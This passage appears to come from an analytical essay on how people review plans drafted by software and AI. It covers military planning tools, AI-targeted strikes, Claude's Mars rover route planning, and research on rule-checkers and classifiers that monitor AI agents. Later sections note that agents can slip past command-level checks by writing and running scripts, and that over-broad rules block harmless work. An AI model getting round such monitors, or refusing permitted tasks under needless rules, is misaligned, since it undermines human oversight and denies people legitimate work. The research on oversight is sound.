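The commander approves an outline, much as the rover teams approved a schedule of activities before anyone wrote the commands. The staff then writes the detailed plan, and commanders review it and decide whether to refine it, adapt it, drop it or carry it out. A plan for a war that hasn't started may go through this review many times.

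### Months or hours

The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning* describes the process as generally the same for long-term campaigns, contingencies and crises, though the products differ. In deliberate planning, staffs spend months on plans for a war that may not happen, and can consult every headquarters involved. But in a crisis they may have only days or hours, so they shorten the steps and consider fewer options.

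A crisis is easier to handle if a plan for something similar already exists. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army sent its VII Corps to Saudi Arabia. Hamilton, in *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia*, reports that the corps had no contingency plan and at first thought planning its transport was less important than it was. When the deployment faltered, the commander of US Army forces in Europe told his own staff to take over. Curiosity's team could cut down a plan that looked too complicated for the shift, but the corps had to do unfamiliar work in a hurry.

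### The four conditions with an enemy

Part of a military plan resembles a closed domain. A staff knows how far an aircraft can fly on a full tank, how much a ship can carry and roughly how likely a missile is to hit its target. Software can store these figures, much as the rover planners' Activity Dictionary stored the power a camera needs. But no such record can list what an opposing commander will do after losing a bridge. Wargaming is meant to deal with this, but it tests a plan only against the enemy moves that the participants think of.

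Likewise, a program can check some of the written limits, but others require judgment. Rules of engagement define when and how forces may use force. A staff may also have a list of sites it must not strike, such as hospitals, and a program can compare a target's coordinates with that list. The law of war also forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody has a formula for that, so a commander judges it with a lawyer's advice. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same strike, which could hardly happen with the flight rule against moving the arm during a drive.

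The limits can also change while people are planning. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes an Air Force experiment in summer 2026 in which the rules of engagement changed during play, as they can in real operations. Staff could not rely on a checking program until somebody had entered each change into it.

Military staffs probably resemble the rover teams most in their expertise. A joint staff has specialists in intelligence, logistics, law and each kind of force, who can object to a plan even if it breaks no rule. But the number of plans they must review varies widely. A headquarters may have a handful of war plans under review, while an air campaign needs a new air tasking order each day, listing every flight.

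Approval is harder to evaluate in war than in Mars missions, because the outcome depends on the enemy as well as on the quality of the plan. Military history is therefore poor evidence for any of the four explanations. Cases where planners used software are more informative, because there is some record of what the software did and who judged the result.

### DART and the deployment to the Gulf

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped planners decide how to move forces. The engineering firm BBN and its partners installed it between 13 and 17 August 1990 at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) recounts how the project then turned to supporting the American build-up in Saudi Arabia.

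A large deployment depends on a database with an entry for each unit or load of cargo, giving its origin, destination and the dates it must move. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, put a medium-sized database at about 7,000 entries and a large one at 40,000. They complained that on the older systems, creating or changing one of these databases often took longer than the crisis it was for.

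With DART, a planner could select a set of entries, including ones with common errors, and change many of them with one command. The planner then chose the ships, aircraft and ports, set whether the Suez Canal would be open, and simulated the movement. Graphs compared the arrivals with the required dates. If too much arrived late, the planner changed the schedule or the transport and ran the simulation again.

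For these plans, people decided which forces to send, and DART helped them check whether the forces could arrive in time. DART did not write the plans, and at the end of 1992 its developers had still not added the function that would generate a deployment database from a list of major forces. In early 1992, after the war, BBN and the research institute SRI International demonstrated a chain of programs that did more. One drafted alternative outline plans with a user's help, another expanded them into deployment databases, and DART's simulation tested whether there was enough transport.

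The evidence on speed comes from the developers. Berliner and colleagues say that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results had often been days and was now minutes. BBN repeats an estimate that DART cut routine analysis of a plan from three days to one. The first figure covers a single step, and the second presumably includes work people still had to do, such as interpreting the results and agreeing changes. The developers also set a design requirement that a crisis staff be able to analyse three courses of action within two hours, but they report no measurement of it.

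The planners judged the results by comparing the simulated arrivals with the dates the operation needed. They could do this because late arrival is a clear fault that a graph can show. The software sped up the arithmetic, but Berliner and colleagues thought that the main limit on analysis had become the planner's ability to use the new tools, and they expected planners to need more professional training.

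DART took little account of the enemy. It supported forecasting the loss of ships and aircraft along the route only in part, if at all. It handled the part of military planning that was most like a rover mission, with known actions and checkable limits. DART is decent evidence that software can help people approve that part of a plan, but it doesn't show whether software can help them approve plans for combat.

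Transportation Command was still developing software during the 2026 war with Iran, when technical staff worked beside its operators (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

### Options in seconds

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software that, unlike DART, proposes how to fight, in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Typically, six companies and a military team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The problems are much smaller than a joint war plan. For example, a tool might suggest a weapon for a target or new routes for aircraft whose base has been damaged.

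The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that the software made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than people.

In July 2025, DASH-2 tested tools that matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management system, told reporters that staff using traditional methods had produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed. Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He expected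 people to keep checking the options for the foreseeable future.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and says the software was about as accurate as people. It reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90 per cent. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made many mistakes, and the next experiment suggests that they did.

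In DASH-3, in September 2025, people and software tools produced full courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those people wrote. People took about 19 minutes and the software took less than one. These are the Air Force's figures, and the article doesn't explain who scored the options or how many they scored.

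Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered when time was short. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and written guidance so its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

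The comparison also sets the best of several tools against a typical human result. The best human crew might have done much better than 48 per cent, and the other tools may have done much worse than 97 per cent. Weather affected the exercise only when organisers announced its effects by hand, so the kind of error the general described after DASH-2 may have had fewer chances to occur.

In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH linked three tools. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team used to complete one tasking in 50 minutes to an hour and now completed five or six. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund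 says the data analysis was still under way.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Share of options that were workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Software on a par with people; 70% in one case |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
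| MASH, May 2026 | Three functions in sequence | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in about the same time | Not reported |

The missing figure for MASH matters because each tool's errors carry over into the next tool's work. If three tools were each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, it would be right about 73 per cent of the time. Battle managers could catch some of these errors by checking the output between steps, but checking takes up part of the time the software saves.

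The Army has a similar project, COA-GPT, which it took to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Soldiers can draw on a shared map to show the software what they intend. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds but gives no figures for how many of the resulting plans would work.

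### Software for a whole headquarters

Thunderforge is closer to the joint planning that the doctrine describes. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the project with Anduril and Microsoft, starting at the Indo-Pacific and European commands, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the unit's complaint that joint planning is slow because staffs must digest a lot of information, consider several courses of action and write detailed plans. The system would combine language models with simulations and wargames played by software agents. That spring Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use it in Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps parts of the command qualify as ready for combat, according to Defense One (2025).

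Scale AI, the seller, claims a 36 per cent cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book. That is far smaller than the 400-fold gain in DASH-2, but the two are hard to compare because a headquarters spends much of its time on meetings and negotiations that software doesn't shorten. The figure covers only time, so it doesn't show whether the plans were better or whether people checked them as carefully.

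Wargames played by software would help if staffs could run hundreds of them instead of two or three. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's view that AI will transform wargames in the coming years. But letting the same model write a course of action and play the enemy is risky, because if it overlooks an ambush when it writes the plan, it may well overlook the ambush when it plays the other side. A staff officer playing the enemy would probably overlook different things.

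### Whether speed defeats review

Approval may become a formality if software offers more options than anyone can read. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it gives an idea of how many reviewers a headquarters would need.

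Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. A language model's fluent recommendations, with their exact coordinates, may look more reliable than they are. Kane and Chaudhry also criticise a Pentagon requirement to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, because it leaves too little time to learn how a new model fails. Operators may then stop trusting the model and work around it. The requirement also makes review harder, because a reviewer whose model keeps changing can't learn from experience which outputs to distrust, as the rover planners did with their software's estimates.

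The DASH experiments partly support the argument. In DASH-2, two companies each produced about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review one company's solutions to a single problem, and the subtle faults that the general described could take longer than a minute to find. In DASH-3, people under pressure forgot the briefing documents while writing plans, and they would probably forget them while reviewing plans too.

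The software can rank the 300 options so that the battle manager examines only the best few, but how well this works depends on how good the options are. If the tool is right 97 per cent of the time, a list of ten has about a 26 per cent chance of including a faulty option. At 70 per cent, the chance is about 97 per cent, so the reviewer should expect at least one faulty option in almost every list.

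The human results give the defender a stronger argument. If 52 per cent of people's options are faulty and 3 per cent of the software's are, a reviewer would have to catch about 94 per cent of the people's faults just to match the software's unreviewed options. It would then be odd to reject the software because people might review its options badly. But the 52 per cent figure comes from stressed people working on unfamiliar problems, and a staff in deliberate planning would have weeks to find its own mistakes. A tactically valid option can also be a bad idea, for instance because it would widen the war, and a commander's approval is largely meant to catch that kind of problem.

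Software may leave reviewers more time for such judgements. The Maritime Executive (2025), drawing on Breaking Defense's reporting, suggests that Thunderforge's biggest benefit may be gathering an operation's logistical details. This can take hundreds of hours, which staff officers could spend on more important questions. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on the 2026 DASH experiment, told Henley that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's attention. DART is a good precedent because it did a slow calculation for planners and left the choice of forces to them.

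The argument applies better to software that checks plans than to software that writes them. DART gave planners an answer they could compare with a date. When a program writes a course of action, its reviewers have to understand something new, and they start with less knowledge of it than the rovers' tactical planner had of a rover's plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described treating some of the software's options, which were "about 80% solutions", as a foundation to build on. This avoids some of the problem, because people who rework a draft have to understand at least the parts they change.

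Staffs may not use the time that software saves for review. Sochia's team used it for more taskings. At five or six an hour, each tasking got about ten minutes, including any checking. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, reports from the same battle lab that many decisions are available and that they come faster and faster. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. New doctrine could set aside some of the saved time for checking, starting with strikes near civilians.

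The Air Force's accounts of these experiments don't include how many of the software's faulty options the crews noticed. The organisers already score the options, so they could measure this fairly easily by giving crews a mixture of sound and faulty ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the crews pass on to the commander.

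## The Mars drives planned by a language model and approved by rover drivers

In the Air Force experiments, the crews had little time, and both the problems and the software were new to them. JPL changed much less in December 2025, when it let a language model draw a rover's route but kept most of the usual process. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the rim of Jezero Crater on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned and rover drivers had reviewed. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

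Software had already been steering rovers for years. Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, maps the ground ahead from camera pictures and picks a path around obstacles. It needs a list of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers had chosen the waypoints for 28 years, usually placing them no more than 100 metres apart. In December Claude chose them, and AutoNav picked the path between them.

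### How Claude drew the routes

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. They first gave it data and lessons from their years of driving the rover, which the model needed to place waypoints well. Neither organisation has published this material, so outsiders can't tell how much of the routes' quality came from the model and how much from the drivers' advice.

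Claude worked from images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and from slopes derived from digital elevation models, which are grids of ground heights. It used them to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. This self-criticism might catch a segment that crosses a boulder field the model has already identified, but it can't do much about a hazard that doesn't show up in the images.

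NASA describes seven waypoints on its map of the 10 December drive, or about one every 35 metres, so Claude or the engineers probably merged the ten-metre segments into longer ones later.

Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission. It is based on XML, which labels each item in a text file so that programs can read it. JPL could therefore run Claude's commands through the simulation it uses every day.

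### Simulation and review

The engineers ran the commands on a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft sends back about itself. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a check of the rover's projected positions and of hazards along the route. The simulation may well have done both, but a compatibility test gives little evidence about whether the ground is safe. The number of variables doesn't resolve this, because checking a variable is not the same as running a separate safety test.

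The rover drivers then reviewed the plans and, in Anthropic's account, needed to make only minor changes. In the one Anthropic describes, ground-level pictures that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly. The drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had, presumably to leave the rover less room to drift towards the sand.

Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and AutoNav is a weak defence against it. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Vandi Verma, the chief engineer for Perseverance's robotic operations, says AutoNav is very good at detecting shapes such as boulders and craters but not so good at texture, so drivers mark sandy patches from Earth for the rover to avoid. Her comments appear in McKinsey's *Mars exploration pushes the boundaries of AI*, an undated interview from before the Claude drives.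 The rover's estimate of its position also becomes less certain as it drives, and it keeps further from the marked hazards to compensate. In a narrow corridor with sand on both sides, those margins could soon leave it no room to drive.

According to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, rover drivers planned the opening stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. AutoNav could pick paths only inside "keep-in zones", boxes laid over the route. JPL's statement that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong.

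That drive took Perseverance two and a half hours, during which it compared several possible paths from moment to moment. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the animation that drivers use afterwards to find out why the rover chose one path over another. Drivers can therefore learn from successful drives as well as failed ones.

### Information the planner didn't have

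JPL reports that Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. Anthropic's account is more believable because the company is admitting a limit on what its own product did, and because the account fits NASA's description of drivers planning the first stretch from the rover's pictures. JPL may have meant only the orbital data, which people also use to plan routes.

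If the drivers had looked only at the orbital images, they might have missed the ripples for the same reason Claude did. They caught the ripples when reviewing the plan because, like the scientist on the Spirit team who remembered the trench, they had another source of information.

The rover drivers improved the route through the corridor although they had not drawn it, which counts against the strongest version of the idea that reviewers must have helped build a plan to review it well. But they had drawn such routes themselves, so the case is little evidence about reviewers who have never done the planner's work.

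The drivers' advantage also shrinks with distance. A rover's cameras show nearby ground well, but for terrain 200 metres away the drivers probably relied on much the same orbital pictures as Claude. Beyond that range, the rover itself provides most of the remaining protection. Its slip check uses visual odometry, which compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved. If the wheels turn much more than the rover advances, the drive stops.

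The accounts suggest roughly the following division of labour.

| Check | Sand near the start | Boulder 200 metres away | Sand 200 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only if the terrain data include it | Only if the terrain data include it | Only if the terrain data include it |
| Drivers | Good, from ground images | Large ones, from orbit | Only what shows from orbit |
| AutoNav | Poor | Good | Poor |
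| Slip check | Once the wheels start to slip | No help | Once the wheels start to slip |

Distant sand is the weak spot, and it will matter more if JPL reaches its goal of kilometre-long drives. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a vision model, trained on Perseverance's data, that rates each part of a picture for hazards that shape alone doesn't reveal, such as sand ripples. The team tested it on Earth, on a vehicle with the same mobility base as Perseverance, and had to run the model on a separate, more powerful computer.

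JPL could also give Claude the ground images. That would probably improve its routes and leave the drivers fewer faults to find. But the drivers would then be checking the routes against images Claude had already used, and could no longer count on knowing something it didn't.

None of this shows that Claude's route was worse than one a person would have drawn from orbital data. Human planners made a similar mistake on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees on the way out of the crater. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that they expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that many drives stopped early, even after the team raised the slip limits. Drivers eventually got the rover up by moving towards the northern side, where rocks were poking out.

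### The four conditions

JPL's engineers let Claude Code, an open-ended agent, work freely, but they restricted the part that mattered most, its output. The plan sent to Mars was a set of drive commands in a format that JPL's software could check. A bad waypoint could still have sent the rover into sand, but the drivers knew what kind of mistake to look for.

The drives were also subject to written limits set by people. One is the steepest tilt AutoNav may accept, which was 16 degrees when Perseverance landed. In spring 2024, steep or rocky ground kept AutoNav from driving at all for about two months, and the team later raised the limit after running simulations. No account mentions a written limit on driving near ripples, so the drivers seem to have changed the corridor on their own judgement.

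The team had only two plans to review, two days apart, for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Neither distance was new to Perseverance. By August 2025 it had driven more than 219 metres in a single sol 37 times, and its record was almost 412 metres.

The pace could change if planning gets faster. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) repeats the estimate. Nobody has published measured times or explained whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing the context and reviewing the result.

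Suppose, as an invented example, that drawing a route takes two hours of a five-hour planning shift. Halving that time saves one hour, or a fifth of the shift. If a driver then needs an extra half hour to check a route they didn't draw, the saving falls to a tenth. Anthropic expects operators to use the saved time for more drives, data and analysis, but doesn't mention more checking. More drives would also mean more routes to review.

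Expert review is the condition the drives met best and the one most at risk. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, which they put at 53 per cent of the robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that because of budget cuts the mission could replace only 40 per cent of them. That would leave the team about a third smaller. The team includes specialists in the arm and in sampling as well as drivers, so the share of drivers lost may have been larger or smaller.

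A shortage of staff makes a model that drafts routes more attractive. Anthropic lists less time spent on training among the benefits, but drivers learn to recognise bad routes through training. Today's reviewers learned by planning drives. A newcomer who mostly approves Claude's routes would get less of that practice, and the effect might not show for years, because experienced colleagues would at first catch what the newcomer missed. JPL could reduce this risk by having trainees draw a route before they see the model's.

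### How much two drives can show

Two successes are weak evidence of reliability. A process that failed three times in ten would have about an even chance of succeeding twice in a row (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The successes also depended on the whole system, including the drivers' corrections and AutoNav. Maimone and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of the mission's driving was autonomous, though their breakdown by driving mode attributes only 75 per cent to the mode that steers around obstacles. Either figure means that AutoNav has done enough driving to get through many stretches of ground with mediocre waypoints.

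On NASA's map, the rover's actual path on 10 December stays very close to the planned one. Claude may have chosen a good route, or there may have been few obstacles. JPL chose the sols and the terrain for the demonstration but hasn't explained how. It describes the terrain as challenging, and Anthropic mentions a field of rocks, but neither gives a measure of difficulty for comparing these drives with others.

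No one had published a comparison with a human planner either. JPL could make one without sending anything to Mars. Drivers and Claude would plan routes over the same ground from the same images, and other drivers would review all the routes without knowing who had drawn them. If the rover had already crossed that ground, JPL would know where it had slipped, and could count how many of those places each planner avoided and how many the reviewers noticed.

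So far, the evidence comes from the two organisations that ran the demonstration, and both had reasons to present it well. Anthropic sells Claude. JPL (2025) opened its Rover Operations Center, which seeks partnerships with AI and space companies, on the day of the 246-metre drive and showed the route planning to guests from those industries. The basic facts are still probably right, since JPL has published a map and an animation based on rover data. The description of the drivers' changes as "minor" is harder to judge without Claude's original waypoints and a list of the edits.

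A technical paper could supply those, but neither organisation appears to have published one. Maimone and colleagues, who include Verma, cover the period of both drives but don't mention Claude. Their paper is about the rover's own capabilities, so the omission doesn't suggest that anything went wrong.

The public record also shows no later drives that a language model planned. The summaries in NASA's *Perseverance Rover Updates* mention none up to mid-November 2026, but NASA published nothing there between late December 2025 and September 2026, and the posts are mostly about geology. Farkas (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*, still describes scientists on Earth setting the waypoints, but this describes the whole mission and would be fair even if Claude had drawn a few more routes. By 11 October 2026 the rover had covered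 45.22 kilometres, about one per cent of it in the two December drives.

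## Whether rules can be written for an open-ended agent

JPL could check Claude's routes because Claude wrote them as drive commands in a format that JPL's software already handled. Most work that people give to agents has no such format. Suppose that once the donor records are in the new database, the charity's director tells the agent to "clean up the project folder", which holds temporary exports, three versions of a script and some spreadsheets. Nobody has a list of the actions that cleaning up may include. The agent could rename, merge, move or delete files, each with a single command.

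Whether the command is safe depends on more than its wording. Deleting every spreadsheet is harmless in a folder of temporary exports but disastrous if one of them is the last copy of the old donor records. The director needs a rule like "don't delete the only copy of anything we might want", and no program can check that by reading the command.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often written rules have this problem. The instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents contained 1,361 rules, of which 1,127 concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. Only 26.4 per cent of these observable rules named everything a checking program would need. "Never push to main directly" does, because "main" is the usual name for a project's official version. "Run the full test suite before committing" does not,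 because the program would also need to know which command runs the tests in that project. For "Do not update dependencies without approval", it would need to know what the user has agreed to that day.

So somebody could have coded about 300 of the 1,361 rules as written, but would have had to read the project or the conversation to make the others usable. Flight rules needed translating too, but a mission did that once for one spacecraft, while an agent's rules may need translating again for each project or request.

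### Testing a plan against a formal model

One way to supply the missing rules is to have a language model propose a plan and a separate program test it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* because they thought language models could not plan by themselves. In their tests, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal.

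In their scheme, the model guesses a plan, and programs called critics look for faults. For a formal planning problem, the main critic is a validator, which steps through the plan, checks that each action's preconditions hold and updates the state with its effects. Any faults are added to the model's next prompt. Within 15 rounds, this raised the success rate to 82 per cent on block-stacking problems and 70 per cent on logistics problems. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics to the specialists in NASA's mission planning, who can at best certify that they have no objection to a plan. People take part when an expert helps write the formal model, once for each domain, and when the user clarifies the goal, once for each problem.

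Language models have since become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares several models with the best conventional planning programs on 360 new problems, using a validator to check every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. The validator is still useful, since Gemini failed on the other 115. In a domain called Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 34. But every problem came with a complete formal model, so these results don't show that anyone could write one for the director's folder.

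In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) try to get the rules from the user's own words. In their example, a family counsellor has to take three relatives (here called Ann, Ben and Cara) from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. Ben has quarrelled with both the others, so he can't be left alone with either.

The counsellor types this in, and a language model drafts a plan. Separately, the system breaks the request into rules of a few fixed types, such as an order of events or things that must never happen together. It writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true. It then translates the formulas back into English, and the counsellor ticks the correct ones or asks for another attempt. Finally, a program called a model checker tests every state in the draft plan against the rules.

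If the draft takes Ann first, it leaves Ben with Cara. The checker reports the broken rule to the counsellor and to the model, which can write up to three plans before the counsellor has to adjust something. One working plan is to take Ben across, return for Ann, bring Ben back, take Cara across, and return for Ben. One participant in the study had never thought of bringing people back.

Twelve people tested Lee and colleagues' system and rated it better than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. These ratings don't show how often the plans were valid. When the researchers removed the step for confirming and correcting rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts, because the system had the rules wrong and they couldn't fix them.

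Users can also set how strictly each rule applies. The checker is less likely to test a looser rule, and breaking one doesn't invalidate the plan. This is a much more casual waiver than those used in the missions, which a manager had to approve. Four participants were unsure what the setting did.

The confirmation step also has a weakness, because the user ticks an English sentence while the checker applies a formula. One of the paper's example rules is that all four people must end up in the counselling room. The printed formula repeats the counsellor where the relatives should be, so a plan that brought only the counsellor there would pass. The error may be in the table rather than the software, but a user who saw only the English sentence would have ticked the rule anyway.

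Mistranslation may be common. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider writing formal rules the bottleneck for the whole approach. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were well formed 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. Current models probably do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. But checking that a formal model is well formed doesn't reveal this kind of error, and neither does solving it. *PDDLCoder* (2026) explains that a planner can solve a formal model and still produce a plan that doesn't do what the user asked.

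### Checking each action before it happens

Rules can also apply to single actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to the user's son, Bob. Any transfer of money triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family and, if so, pauses the agent to ask the user. A payment to the son goes through, but if the agent has picked a new colleague also called Bob, the user gets a permission prompt. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The checks take a few milliseconds.

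This is close to a flight rule. It works if somebody keeps the list of family members up to date and has anticipated that the agent might confuse one Bob with another.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for a programming agent and a simulated household robot. The rules intercepted over 90 per cent of the programming agent's unsafe code and all of the robot's hazardous actions, but the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The researchers based the rules on the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results mainly show that rules stop the harms they were written for. Twenty-five rules covered 750 risky programming requests, and the researchers expect new kinds of risk to need new rules.

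OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a few examples, and these caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some were too narrow and treated only the files named in the examples as sensitive. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, the model banned all pouring, which would stop the robot watering a plant. The hand-written rule instead listed the things that may get wet.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted such mistakes in rules for customer-service agents. A language model turned a company's written policy into rules about when to block each tool, and a program then compared the rules with the list of tools. The program found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline (37 per cent) and in 7 of 53 for a shop (13 per cent). The shop's policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, and the resulting rule blocked every tool until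 then, including the tools that confirm identity.

Other mistaken rules had no visible defect. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned asking while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old successful conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

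Once the defective rules were removed, the rest worked well. Among actions that changed something, such as a booking, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent at the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent at the shop. The airline agent also succeeded more consistently when it repeated a task, although it made only 116 changes instead of 353. But the airline agent had 14 tools, each with a fixed set of inputs, so this was already a closed domain.

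Rules are harder to apply when the possible actions aren't listed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test on 483 recorded cases, in which a tool counted as destructive if its name contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge". A tool called "clean_folder" would not have matched. If a case's final action fitted none of the categories, no rule could apply, and the researchers counted the case as a miss. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that works on any command-line instruction, testing whether the program exists, the syntax is correct and the options are real. This prevents some accidents, but a valid command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

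An agent can also write a script that does something forbidden and then run it, and a rule that checks only the agent's own commands may not catch this. Zheng and colleagues therefore enforce rules in the operating system, where a script's effects can be detected like those of any other command. The agent writes many of the rules itself, because it has already read the project and can work out, for example, which command runs the tests. It can add restrictions but can't loosen any that were in place before it started.

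The researchers tested ActPlane on 190 recorded situations, 114 with a violation and 76 without, and compared it with pattern-matching rules of the kind AgentSpec uses. ActPlane left 28 violations uncorrected and wrongly blocked 18 of the harmless cases, while pattern matching left 76 violations uncorrected and wrongly blocked 28 harmless cases. Nearly all of ActPlane's wrongful blocks came from rules that were too broad. When the researchers showed the rule-writing model the evidence from the 28 failures, one revision of its rules fixed 26 of them, so the rules can improve quickly after somebody has found the failure.

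In a second test, a model tried to write rules for 361 workplace tasks from their descriptions alone. The rules stopped 78 of the 106 tasks that had ended unsafely without them, but were also triggered in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe. For 58 tasks, the model wrote no rule because the description named nothing specific to block, as might well be the case with "Clean up the project folder".

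### Rules in ordinary language

Claude Code, the agent JPL's engineers used for the Mars routes, has an auto mode that relies on rules no conventional program could apply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a Claude model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

The software allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. The user can review and undo those edits through version control. Everything else, including most commands, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

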